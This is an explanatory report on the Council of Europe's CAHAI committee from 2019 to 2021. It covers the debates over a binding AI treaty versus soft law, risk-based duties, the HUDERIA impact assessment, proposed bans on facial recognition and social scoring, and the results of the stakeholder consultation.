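# The debates inside CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on artificial intelligence (2019–2021)

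## What was CAHAI, and why did it propose a treaty instead of guidance?

The Council of Europe is an organisation of European states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, that works to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union and has many more members, with 47 states in 2021, including Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Its members negotiate treaties, which bind every state that ratifies them, and adopt non-binding recommendations and guidelines, usually called soft law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court to hear complaints against states.

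CAHAI, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was a temporary body of the Council of Europe. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, made up of member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, created it on 11 September 2019. According to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI's task was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. That framework could be a new treaty, recommendations, a revision of older treaties or some mixture, and CAHAI's members argued over the choice for much of the committee's existence.

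Each of the 47 governments chose its own representatives, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page. Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States took part as observer states. The EU, UN bodies and the OECD also took part, as did companies in partnership with the Council of Europe, and civil society and research groups that CAHAI admitted as observers. Russia, a Council of Europe member until March 2022, participated actively, and one of its diplomats co-led a sub-group with a British official. Some of the outsiders wrote text as well as commenting on it. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights group, reported that its board secretary had spent four months helping to write the feasibility study.

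Three working groups did most of the work between plenary meetings. The Policy Development Group wrote the feasibility study in 2020 and later worked on impact assessment and on AI in the public sector. The Legal Frameworks Group drafted the proposed contents of a binding text in 2021. The Consultations and Outreach Group consulted institutions outside the committee. CAHAI's final product, called the Elements in this report, drew on the work of all three.

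The secretariat wrote the reports of these meetings, and most of them attribute views to "some delegations" or "certain members" without naming them. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) on the February 2021 plenary, for instance, notes that one delegation disliked the wording of question 40 in the consultation questionnaire, but does not identify the delegation. In the published version, that question concerned a ban on facial recognition. The sub-groups' papers stayed closed to the public, and the agenda in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the Legal Frameworks Group's meeting of 31 May and 1 June marks them "Confidential". At that meeting the secretariat also reminded members that they were still working as experts, so even a named speaker there may not have stated a government's position. The exception is the full report on the December 2020 plenary,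 which names delegations throughout.

### Soft law or an umbrella convention

The Policy Development Group met online on 15 and 16 October 2020 to review a draft of the feasibility study, and members disagreed over the form of the response, starting with the introduction. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), some objected to any mention of a legally binding response there. They wanted an objective document that kept all options open without favouring any. Others replied that CAHAI needed clear guidance from the group, which a bare list of options would not provide.

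When the group reached the chapter on form, some delegates argued for soft law, saying that non-binding texts guide national lawmaking and help binding national law to develop. Earlier in the meeting, some members had raised a related worry that any regulation interferes with people's freedom. They thought states should regulate only where they must, and so needed to know precisely where existing standards failed.

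Other delegates wanted what they called a comprehensive umbrella convention, a single treaty with general principles for all uses of AI and more detailed standards for particular fields beneath it. They pointed out that existing treaties covered only parts of the subject. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, and its updated version, Convention 108+, are relevant to AI, but not to every use of it. Some members added that states outside Europe can join a Council of Europe convention, and that the treaty would work better the more countries it covered.

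The group settled on combining a binding "mother convention or framework convention" with soft law for fields that needed extra guidance. This gave each side the instrument it cared about, and the soft law addressed the worry that a treaty would become outdated as the technology changed. The organisation's staff had also influenced the group a little, by asking for something closer to what the second camp wanted than to a neutral list. Claudia Luciani, one of the organisation's directors, told the group early in the meeting that member states expected concrete indications, including on the possibility of a binding instrument. The secretariat later told the group to be as clear as possible about the form it favoured.

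### The options in the feasibility study

The Council of Europe's feasibility study, which CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020, sets out the arguments for and against each form the instrument could take.

States could amend the treaties they already had. Adding AI-related rights to the European Convention on Human Rights through a protocol would be the strongest commitment available to them, and it would establish those rights without waiting for a suitable case to reach the European Court of Human Rights. But a protocol suits broad rights better than detailed requirements, binds only the states that ratify it, and would send technical disputes to a court that already has too many cases. Updating Convention 108+ or the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, would let states use networks they have already built, such as their data protection authorities. However,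 Convention 108+ is limited to individuals and personal data, and states had only finished revising it in 2018. Adding a protocol and updating these conventions together would cover more issues but take even longer.

A new treaty could be either a convention or a framework convention. A convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and general duties and leaves each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. Both bind states equally under international law. The difference matters most to individuals, because even after their state ratifies a framework convention, they usually cannot invoke its rights directly until the state passes its own legislation.

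The study contains a serious argument against a detailed convention, which is that it might be premature. Rigid rules could deter states from signing or, if many signed, hold back useful research. A framework convention reduces both risks, and its parties can add more detailed protocols later, as happened when the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine gained a protocol prohibiting human cloning. Ratification is still a problem for any treaty, because a state can vote for a text and sign it but can't be forced to ratify it. According to the study, a treaty without support from observer states could also split international regulation further.

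The study acknowledges that soft law is quick to put in place, easy to revise and acceptable to more parties, but concludes that it is not enough on its own. Voluntary codes lack effective means of enforcement, and states have "positive obligations" under the European Convention on Human Rights, meaning duties to actively protect people's rights as well as to refrain from violating them. A government cannot meet these obligations by relying on companies' good intentions.

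This argument is strong against self-regulation, but it does not by itself justify a treaty, because a state's own parliament can pass binding rules on AI. The study gives further reasons for an international text: common rules across borders, legal certainty for companies and states, and more trust in products from abroad. The strength of these reasons depends on how badly the existing rules fall short, and several governments were unconvinced on that point.

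### The governments with doubts

More than 200 people joined the online plenary of 15 to 17 December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on that plenary records several states' reservations about the draft feasibility study. The Netherlands, Russia, Sweden and Israel wanted a neutral conclusion that did not promote one instrument over another. The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel also found the analysis of legal gaps unclear and not thorough enough. Canada shared the Dutch and Swedish concerns about the conclusions and asked for a closer look at how current instruments addressed the risks. Japan urged careful thought before any further step towards a binding text and remarked on the difficulty of regulating something nobody could define. The United States supported adopting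 both regulatory and non-regulatory instruments.

The Netherlands and Germany disagreed most sharply. The Dutch delegation held that an instrument's effectiveness is a separate question from its legal status, and that hard law is not necessarily the best answer to the problems AI raises. Germany replied that effectiveness and legal certainty go together, and that this called for a new and specific legal instrument. Germany's argument holds only if the existing rules leave people uncertain, and the Dutch and the Swedes thought the study had not yet shown that.

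Some evidence of gaps in the current rules did come up in the debate. Ireland observed that the Budapest Convention covers criminal offences against computer data, so a protocol to it would miss uses of AI that do harm without being crimes. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported that its recent research had confirmed gaps. The representative of the committee responsible for Convention 108 supported a separate AI instrument. This support deserves some weight, because that committee might have been expected to argue for extending its own treaty. Switzerland thought the study showed the gaps reasonably well for a document of its length.

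The doubters did not stop the study, but the cautious wording of its final paragraph suited them. It invites the Committee of Ministers to have CAHAI work on a suitable framework, of which a binding instrument "could" form one part and soft law another. Russia and Sweden had reminded the plenary that the ministers would make the final choice of format. Delegations evidently cared about that paragraph. In February 2021 one of them asked for the full report on the December plenary to be corrected to match it, and the committee agreed, according to the Council of Europe's February report.

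Casper Klynge, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, told the plenary that a responsible approach to AI needed a legal framework, and he spoke of the part observers had to play in working towards an international convention. Notes by a participant, Istanbul Bilgi University's *CAHAI 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2020), add that Microsoft supported the draft study and that Klynge also discussed the benefits of AI in health, transport and education and the company's own ethical work. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, went further the following year. Its *AI policy, message delivered* calls for "robust, clear, legally binding" regulation from both the Council of Europe and the EU. The two differ in emphasis, since a "legal framework" can include a good deal of soft law, while ECNL wanted binding rules. One executive's speech is weak evidence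 about business in general, and the consultation is a better source for that.

### What 260 institutions answered

CAHAI consulted institutions, not private individuals, from the end of March to 9 May 2021. It planned to give the results to the Legal Frameworks Group as a "non-binding support tool", according to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*. The questionnaire had 50 numbered items, most of them multiple choice or scales of agreement. Replies came from 260 institutions, 234 of them based in Europe: 73 public bodies, 50 businesses, 80 civil society organisations, 53 academic institutions and 4 from the internet's technical community. Institutions chose whether to respond, so the percentages describe only those that did, not any wider population.

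Three consultation questions directly concerned the choice between law and guidance. The table gives their results, as reported in the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021).

| Statement put to respondents | Disagreed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by companies is more efficient than government regulation | 75.5% | about 12% |
| Self-regulation by companies is sufficient | 85% | about 6% |
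| Existing legal instruments, binding or not, are sufficient | 74% | about 10% |

The remaining respondents were indifferent, had no opinion or gave no answer. Those who found existing instruments insufficient could tick several reasons. The most common, with 137 mentions, was that these instruments provide a basis but fail to protect people effectively against the risks of AI. Respondents also cited a lack of principles specific to AI (127 mentions) and a lack of specific rights for the people affected (123). Only 22 said that existing law creates barriers to AI.

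The analysis does not break these answers down by group, so we can't check the obvious suspicion that companies answered differently from campaigners. But only 16 of the 260 institutions agreed that self-regulation was sufficient. Even if all 16 were businesses, at least 34 of the 50 businesses that replied did not agree. Business opinion could have been much more divided on the milder claim that self-regulation is more efficient than government regulation, since 31 institutions agreed with it.

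The draft analysis concludes that stakeholders "overwhelmingly" support a legally binding instrument, with 74% in favour, but respondents were not asked whether they wanted a treaty. The 74% appears to be the share who thought existing instruments were insufficient, and a respondent could think that but want better guidelines or national legislation instead. Three questions about systems that pose different levels of risk provide better evidence. On each, between 52% and 61% chose regulation by binding law, and no more than 28% chose self-regulation. These answers show a preference for law over voluntary codes, but not whether respondents wanted the law to be national or international.

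The consultation also came too late to explain the choice, although the replies supported it. The Policy Development Group had agreed on a binding text accompanied by soft law in October 2020, and the ministers took their position on 21 May 2021, twelve days after the consultation closed and about a month before the draft analysis was ready.

### From "could" to "should"

The ministers met in Hamburg. Ten days later, CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, described the outcome to the Legal Frameworks Group. According to the Council of Europe's report on that group's meeting, he said the ministers had confirmed that the organisation "may engage in elaborating" a binding transversal text, meaning a single text that applies across all sectors. It would set out broad principles, and binding or non-binding texts for particular sectors could complement it as necessary.

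The officials at the meeting were careful to treat "may" as permission, not an instruction. The group was looking at a set of model provisions that much resembled a draft treaty. Luciani called them a "mock-up" that would help members decide what to include, and she and a fellow director, Jan Kleijssen, stressed that nobody was negotiating yet. Some delegations wondered whether one document should try to cover every element when agreement on all of them might not be possible.

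By then, the European Commission had also proposed its own AI regulation, in April 2021. This gave a new reason to question whether a treaty was worth pursuing, because 27 of the 47 member states could expect binding rules anyway. Kleijssen answered that the EU proposal was directed at the market and therefore complemented CAHAI's work. Strojin cited early analyses that found ample room for both. The stronger reply is probably the umbrella-convention camp's argument from October that a Council of Europe treaty could cover states that EU legislation does not bind, both in Europe and outside it.

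That reply became part of the final text, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which CAHAI adopted on 2 December 2021. Paragraph 7 recommends drafting the treaty so that states outside the region can join easily, provided they share the organisation's standards. It cites the Budapest Convention, which then had 66 parties, and Convention 108, which had 55, as proof that this can work. In paragraph 4, CAHAI says that an appropriate legal framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", and that further texts, binding or not, may be needed for particular sectors. This kept the October 2020 compromise almost intact but replaced the feasibility study's "could" with "should".

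The sceptics lost the argument over the form of the instrument, but the Elements met some of their concerns. The Elements do not aim to set detailed technical parameters, and they propose new rights only where careful examination shows that existing standards do not protect people well enough. This condition is close to the Netherlands' position a year earlier that every new right would need its own justification.

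CAHAI's mandate ended with 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among those that signed that day. The negotiators chose a framework convention, the looser of the two treaty forms in the feasibility study. The study's warning about ratification still applies, because signing the convention does not make a state a party to it. The convention required five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

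## Should duties depend on risk, or should everyone have the same rights?

CAHAI's members worked with two ideas about how much a treaty should require of the people who build and use each AI system. Under a risk-based approach, duties grow with the risk a use of AI poses, so a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI has much more to do than an office that filters spam. Under a rights-based approach, everyone has certain protections, such as a way to challenge a decision, whatever the system's risk class.

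The case for the risk-based approach is largely about cost. A thorough assessment takes time and money, and if every system needed one, organisations would spend much of that money on harmless software. Supporters also hoped clear rules would help developers. Peggy Valcke of Belgium and Riccardo Villa of Italy co-chaired the Legal Frameworks Group, where most of this debate took place. In *Progress Report* (2021), they told CAHAI that the approach was meant to stimulate responsible work on AI, not to stifle it.

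The best argument for protections that do not depend on a system's risk class is that the class rests on a prediction of harm, which can be wrong. According to the Council of Europe's feasibility study, a system's impact depends on its design, its purpose, its data and the setting in which people use it. The study adds that a system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if it is applied to millions. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit is still harmed, even if the system was low-risk on average.

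Rights mostly help people who know that something went wrong and have the means to complain, while duties based on risk can prevent the harm. The two approaches are therefore easier to combine than the question suggests. The group argued less about which to choose than about who would classify systems and what minimum should apply to all of them.

### Who decides what is high risk?

The Secretariat's model provisions, which the Legal Frameworks Group discussed on 1 June 2021, left states some discretion over which systems to call "high risk". According to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting, each state would assess systems against criteria in its own law. The Secretariat asked the group whether it preferred this or a text that listed the high-risk uses. National discretion would have made the treaty easier to sign, but the same system could then have been high-risk in one country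 and low-risk in another, which would have undercut the aim of common rules.

At the plenary of 5 to 7 July, Valcke and Villa asked whether the treaty should contain common requirements for risk assessment or only oblige each state to create its own system. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021), all the delegations that spoke on this wanted clear, common criteria, but the report does not give their number. The plenary also heard a call for balanced assessments that would provide "certainty and nuance".

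Some delegations tried again at the Policy Development Group's October meeting, proposing that each state define for itself what an impact assessment must contain. The majority disagreed, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting.

Common criteria are much weaker than a common list of high-risk uses, because two governments can apply the same criteria to the same system and reach different answers. In paragraph 20 of the Council of Europe's Elements, CAHAI said only that some of the criteria "may need to be enshrined" in the treaty so that states would apply them consistently.

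Members also had to consider how many risk classes there should be. Valcke and Villa wrote of at least two, low and high. ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), addressed to the EU, rejected a low-high split as too simple and proposed at least five levels. Adding levels makes each threshold matter less but creates more thresholds to argue about. The Legal Frameworks Group spoke of low, medium and high in September. The final text gives "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk" only as examples, and a system in the last class could be banned.

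### Minimum safeguards for every system

At the Legal Frameworks Group's meeting on 20 and 21 September, several members said the treaty should not be limited to safeguards for high-risk systems. They argued that no AI application is free of risk, though some are low-risk. According to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting, the group agreed on minimum safeguards for all AI applications, with specific provisions for high-risk ones.

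Earlier in the same meeting, however, the group had agreed that the treaty should cover only AI applications that pose a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The two agreements are consistent only if every application poses such a risk, which CAHAI never fully accepted. The feasibility study had acknowledged that a system might have no effect on these values in a particular context, and paragraph 32 of the Elements says the same of some public-sector systems. The Elements avoid this conflict by applying the treaty to all AI systems "with a particular focus" on those that may pose risks.

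A better argument for minimum requirements for every system is that nobody can classify a system's risk without knowing something about it, whether or not risk-free AI exists. Paragraph 5 of the Elements therefore applies the basic principles needed to determine risk, such as transparency requirements, to all AI systems. Paragraph 22 adds minimum safeguards for every system and further provisions in proportion to its risk class.

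In November the group went a little further and deleted the word "significant" wherever the draft referred to risk. According to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting, members did not want to quantify a level of risk, because any risk could in principle cause harm. The deletion removed a possible loophole, because a company could have argued that its system's risks were real but not significant. Duties still vary, since paragraph 5 requires them to be proportionate to the risk.

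### The rights of the person affected

The strongest rights-based part of the Elements is in paragraphs 39 and 40. Their safeguards apply whenever someone uses an AI system, whatever its risk class, to make or inform a decision that affects a person's legal rights or "other significant interests". In September some members had found the draft's phrase "rights and obligations" too narrow, and the wider wording met their concern.

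People affected by such decisions would have at least these rights:

- to an effective remedy before a national authority, which can be a court;
- to be told that AI plays a part in the decision;
- to deal with a human in addition to an AI system or instead of one;
- to know whether they are dealing with an AI system or a human.

National law would determine how people exercise these rights, and could limit them where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Paragraph 34 adds a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions, including those that AI only informed. This right also has an exception for "competing legitimate overriding grounds", which the Elements do not define. A government could easily argue, for example, that they include the need to keep its fraud controls secret.

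The September draft referred to new rights. The group agreed that the Secretariat would reword this to emphasise reinforcing existing rights, and to say that this applied where the law had gaps. One reason for caution about new rights is that human rights law already covers AI. A second set of similar rights could fragment the law, a danger CAHAI acknowledged in paragraph 15, or might suggest that the older rights did not apply to AI.

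But the existing rights leave gaps. Convention 108+, the updated data protection treaty, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless their views are taken into account. If an official signs off on the computer's recommendation, the state can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Paragraph 34 would close that gap for public bodies, whether it is called a new right or a stronger version of an existing one.

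The more important question was whether the treaty would give rights directly to individuals or oblige states to protect people through their own laws. In paragraph 17 CAHAI leaned towards combining the two "where feasible and necessary", which did not firmly commit it to direct rights.

### HUDERIA, step by step

The Policy Development Group worked on a method for finding out how risky a system is, called the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment (HUDERIA). To see how it would work under the Elements, suppose a national benefits agency wants to use a system that scores 300,000 welfare claimants every month and sends the 3,000 with the highest scores to fraud investigators, who can suspend payments.

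The agency would begin with an initial review, which every AI system has to undergo. A full assessment would normally be mandatory only if this review found "clear and objective indications" of relevant risks. CAHAI left the exact indications for later work. The Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), a draft for the Policy Development Group, suggested looking at a system's scale, its purpose and how it affects people. The welfare system would raise concerns on all three, so the agency would go on to the four main steps.

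1. Risk identification. The agency works out which rights the system could affect. Here they would include privacy, equal treatment and access to a fair hearing for anyone whose payments stop.
2. Impact assessment. The agency estimates how likely and how severe each effect is. It looks at the quality of the data, the number of people involved, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. It can repay a benefit it stopped by mistake, but that will not undo an eviction.
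3. Governance assessment. The agency establishes who is responsible for what. The company that built the system, the officials who set the cut-off score and the investigators all have a part, and claimants need to know where to complain.
4. Mitigation and evaluation. The agency might remove a variable that works against single parents, or require an investigator to read the file before suspending payments. It then keeps checking the results.

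The assessment can change the risk class that the initial review suggested. The agency would also have to reassess the system if it changed substantially, or if officials started using the scores for another purpose, such as deciding who gets public housing. CAHAI also wanted affected people to take part in the assessment, and more extensively where the impact was more severe, so the agency should consult claimants as well as its supplier.

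Democracy and the rule of law are harder to assess than individual rights because there is less agreement on what to measure. Teves and Turbek (2021), co-chairs of the Policy Development Group, reported in *Progress Report* that the group had agreed to use human rights as proxies for both. For instance, if the welfare system makes it harder to get a fair hearing, that is also evidence of damage to the rule of law. Members later found the term "proxies" unclear, and the Elements use the same approach without the term.

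The four steps do not require an independent assessor, so the agency could judge its own project. ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments*, a paper written for CAHAI, warned that there was no standardised process for such assessments "that can be considered truly accountable". The Elements partly address this for public bodies by suggesting independent audits where appropriate, and public registers that would include the result of each HUDERIA.

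### Why HUDERIA leaves out the benefits

In March 2021, members of the Policy Development Group debated whether an impact assessment should cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Some stressed the importance of the positive effects, but many thought the assessment's main purpose was to identify and reduce risks, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting. The group agreed to cover the benefits elsewhere, particularly in its work on AI in the public sector.

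The May draft explained that an assessment is supposed to detect possible infringements of rights, and that weighing these against benefits is a separate decision about whether to use the system. If the agency decides to go ahead despite an infringement, it has to show that the interference is proportionate and necessary in a democratic society. Keeping the two stages apart seems right, because if savings and discrimination went into one score, a large enough saving could hide the discrimination, and a court could not easily tell what the agency had known.

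Delegations raised the question again at the July plenary, where one view was that the process could also consider benefits. Most delegations preferred to concentrate on risks so that the tool would be practical. The final text follows the majority, stating that HUDERIA is not designed to balance negative and positive impacts, and it leaves the consideration of legitimate interests to a later stage.

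### Why the model stayed outside the treaty

In November, CAHAI's Legal Frameworks Group clarified that the possible legal instrument should include impact assessment, but not necessarily the HUDERIA model for carrying it out. The Elements describe the model as a non-binding supplement to the treaty.

There were practical reasons for this. At the Secretariat's request, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had written a detailed, 355-page version of the method. The Secretariat told the Policy Development Group in October that this was only a reference document and that nobody expected the group to adopt it. States could hardly have ratified anything so long, or amended it each time the technology changed. CAHAI also thought it would be "unjustifiably costly and burdensome" to require assessments that diverged from states' own supervisory systems.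 But a state can comply with a general duty to assess risk while using a much weaker method.

At its October meeting, the Policy Development Group unanimously approved Chapter XII of the Elements, on impact assessment, and Chapter XIII, on AI in the public sector. The Russian delegation afterwards told the Secretariat that it could not approve the text of Chapter XII or support including Chapter XIII.

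The plenary adopted the Elements unanimously in December. Russia did not block them but made a statement, which is appended to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021). Russia said that both chapters should be interpreted in line with Chapters I to XI, for consistency, and that the need for another instrument on the public sector was "not evident", because the treaty would already cover that field. The second point is reasonable, since Chapter VII also deals with public bodies, though in less detail. The statement did not change the wording of either chapter.

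### The EU's classes and the treaty's lack of them

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was much more definite. It banned a few practices, listed high-risk uses in an annex, required transparency from systems such as chatbots and left most other AI to voluntary codes. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data and show that they met the rules before putting a system on the market. The EU regulates the safety of many products this way, which explains Kleijssen's remark that the proposal was directed at the market.

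The welfare system would probably have been high-risk under the Commission's proposal, because the annex listed systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The supplier would have known this from the list, without waiting for a government to apply general criteria. But the proposal gave the claimant no right to complain to a regulator, whereas CAHAI wanted claimants to have a remedy and human review. The final AI Act of 2024 narrowed this difference by adding a right to complain and, for many high-risk uses, a right to an explanation.

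The Framework Convention of 2024 keeps the risk-based approach but leaves each state to classify risks, instead of setting fixed classes. Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must be "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate", take account of how severe and probable the harm is, and include monitoring and documentation. On classification, the treaty is closer to the Secretariat's model text of June 2021 than to a common system of classes.

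The individual rights also became looser. States must provide remedies and procedural safeguards, but the treaty has no express right to human review, and states need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with AI. The safeguards apply where a system "significantly" affects human rights, which brings back a version of a word that the Legal Frameworks Group had deleted. The secretariat of CAHAI's successor also used it in a draft risk methodology about contexts likely to pose "significant levels of risk", a confidential document that the civil liberties group Statewatch published.

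In November 2024, CAHAI's successor adopted a HUDERIA methodology, which the Council of Europe describes as guidance for both public and private actors. It is still voluntary in 2026, and a state can meet its duties under Article 16 with a different method. The EU's high-risk rules are binding but have run into delays. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of them, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving this to as late as December 2027 for listed uses, including welfare decisions, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

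## Should some uses of AI be banned?

Some CAHAI members thought a few uses of AI were too harmful to be made acceptable through impact assessments or human review, which can change how a system works or who checks it. The committee called these uses "red lines". A state can ban such a use or impose a moratorium, a temporary halt that it can lift if the risk falls.

The debate was mostly about two uses of AI. One was remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance by their faces, gait or other physical features, often without their knowledge. The other was social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result.

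According to the Council of Europe's report on the Policy Development Group's October 2020 meeting, some members said that individual or even collective remedies might not protect people enough when AI harms society as a whole, which could justify specific restrictions or moratoriums. If police cameras identified everyone at a demonstration, people who stayed home from the next one as a result would lose some of their freedom of assembly, but they would have no official decision about them to appeal.

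### Ten candidates in the first draft

The group was reviewing a draft of the feasibility study dated 13 October 2020. The Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020) listed ten uses that could need a ban, a moratorium or strict conditions:

- facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition, by states or private actors;
- AI-powered mass surveillance, including through location and online behaviour;
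- tracking, profiling, scoring or nudging people through biometric and behaviour recognition;
- social scoring;
- covert AI systems;
- deepfakes and "DeepEmotion" systems;
- human-AI interfaces;
- AI agents in charge of lethal force, military or not;
- autonomous agents that distribute vital resources such as food, water and health care;
- "massive financial automated trade agents".

The draft allowed exceptional use for purposes such as national security or medical treatment. The law would have to provide specifically for such use, which would also have to be evidence-based, necessary and proportionate. It would be allowed only in controlled environments and, where applicable, for limited periods.

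Some members opposed having a list at all, saying it did not fit with an earlier chapter of the draft, which explained that the same image recognition technology can be low-risk in an amateur photo app and high-risk in medicine. The objection was fair, because several items named a technology without saying how it would be used. "Human-AI interfaces", for example, could mean a brain implant or an ordinary chatbot.

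The alternative discussed at the meeting was to apply red lines more generally to applications that breach human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But a use that breaches human rights is already unlawful, so such a ban adds little unless somebody specifies which uses it covers.

The group agreed to redraft the section, and the final feasibility study gave only a few examples, including social scoring, covert manipulation and remote biometric recognition that could lead to mass surveillance. By the time CAHAI adopted the Elements a year later, the examples no longer included covert manipulation.

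### Four questions from Turkey and Spain

Leyla Keser Berber of Turkey and Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain led the Legal Frameworks Group's sub-group on red lines. On 31 May 2021 they presented its work and put four questions to the group:

- Should the text distinguish between uses that call for a ban and uses that call for a moratorium?
- Should red lines also cover "high risk" uses?
- How should states regulate systems whose risks are unknown?
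- Should the criteria for a ban be cumulative, so that a use must meet all of them, or alternative, so that one is enough?

In January 2021 another Council of Europe committee, the one responsible for Convention 108, partly answered this question in non-binding guidelines on facial recognition. According to the Council of Europe's *Facial recognition*, the guidelines proposed prohibiting its use for the sole purpose of determining a person's skin colour, religion, sex, ethnic origin, age, health or social status. For public and semi-public spaces, Digital Watch's *Council of Europe calls for strict regulation of facial recognition* reports that the committee recommended a democratic debate on a possible moratorium until a complete analysis of the impact on human rights was available. It is sensible to ban uses whose purpose is wrong in itself and to place a moratorium on those that nobody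 understands well enough yet.

According to the Council of Europe's report on the May meeting, some CAHAI delegations felt that states should always consider a ban or moratorium when a risk was unacceptable. Others thought mitigation could be used even for extreme risks. This was partly a dispute about words, since a risk that safeguards reduce far enough is no longer unacceptable. But the delegations also had to decide whether a dangerous system may keep running while its owner finds out if the safeguards work.

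Some delegations argued that social scoring may have benefits, and that a risk assessment should establish where these outweigh the risk. The report does not record which benefits they had in mind. A landlord, for instance, could plausibly use scores to reduce unpaid rent, but the harm would fall on people with low scores, who would be worse off even if the benefits were greater overall.

The group saw three ways to write red lines into the treaty: general criteria for states to put into national law, a single list of problematic applications on which states agreed, or both. Members wanted legal certainty, with a clear threshold and clearly indicated exceptions, but also a text that would not become outdated. A list is better for legal certainty and criteria are better for keeping the text current, which is probably why the group kept changing its mind.

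### What the consultation showed about bans

The 260 institutions that answered CAHAI's consultation in spring 2021 were more willing to ban AI systems proven to cause harm than systems likely to cause it. According to the Council of Europe's draft analysis, 55% wanted to ban systems "proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy or the rule of law", 6% did not, and 34% chose "other". Few of those who chose "other" explained their answer, but the analysis describes in detail one alternative, under which states would ban systems designed to infringe rights, require the owners of other harmful systems to correct them, and remove a system only if its owner failed to do so.

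For each of the three questions on levels of risk, respondents chose one answer. Most preferred binding law, but the options also included a ban or a moratorium.

| Harm the system might cause | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and likely | 28.8% | 10.8% | 51.9% |
| Severe but unlikely | 6.9% | 13.5% | 61.2% |
| Minor but likely | 4.2% | 4.6% | 57.7% |

Even for severe and likely harm, bans and moratoriums together drew only about 40% support. This matters because most decisions about red lines concern risk, and a government that waits for proof of a violation acts only after the system has hurt someone.

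Respondents were much more united about social scoring than about facial recognition. About 78% agreed that public institutions should not use AI to promote or discredit a particular way of life or opinion, with social scoring given as the example, and about 10% disagreed. However, the statement did not cover private companies, or a score based on something like late rent.

Fifty-three percent of institutions (137) supported a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, 25% (64) opposed it, and 22% were undecided or indifferent. In June the Consultations and Outreach Group called the question polarising and saw "no clear majority in favour or against", according to the Council of Europe's report on its meeting. That slightly understates the support, since about two thirds of those with an opinion favoured a ban.

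Another pair of questions helps to explain the difference. Institutions could pick up to five types of AI system that posed the greatest risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and 166 picked the scoring of individuals while 164 picked facial recognition for law enforcement. When asked which systems had the greatest potential to protect those values, 43 picked facial recognition for law enforcement and only 7 picked scoring.

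The outreach group found a high degree of consensus on human oversight and strong safeguards for facial recognition. In the consultation, 82% agreed that a human should always review facial recognition results before anyone uses them in ways that affect a person's freedom. Human review would help people the software mistakes for suspects, a real danger given that many respondents said it was less accurate for people with darker skin. But review would do very little about mass surveillance, because the cameras have already scanned everyone by the time an officer checks a match. Making the software more accurate could make this surveillance worse.

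### Campaigners, companies and governments

Civil society groups cared about surveillance far more than other respondents did. Their comments on risky applications used the word "surveillance" almost 200 times, compared with just under 20 in replies from public bodies and barely 10 in those from companies. Public bodies sent almost as many replies as civil society groups, so the number of replies doesn't explain the difference. The draft analysis concluded that civil society's expectations of the legal framework differed widely from those of the other two sectors.

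Some of the campaigners' replies may not have been independent. ECNL (2021) published a guide with model answers to the survey, which it said were meant to uphold human rights in the best way. Coordinated replies can still be sincere, but the 53% may reflect how organised each side was as well as how many institutions had separately decided that a ban was needed.

Campaigners made more specific demands outside the consultation. In a June 2021 letter, more than 170 signatories, including Access Now, Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and Human Rights Watch, called for a global ban on biometric recognition that enables mass and discriminatory surveillance. They rejected safeguards as a substitute because they thought the capacity to identify and track people everywhere was itself harmful.

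Companies mostly asked for rules, and the Council of Europe's draft study cites Microsoft's 2018 call for public regulation of facial recognition as an example. Unlike a ban, such regulation lets a company keep selling the product. In June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, which it later extended. Because Amazon could end this voluntary moratorium whenever it liked, the decision is weak evidence that it would have welcomed a legal one.

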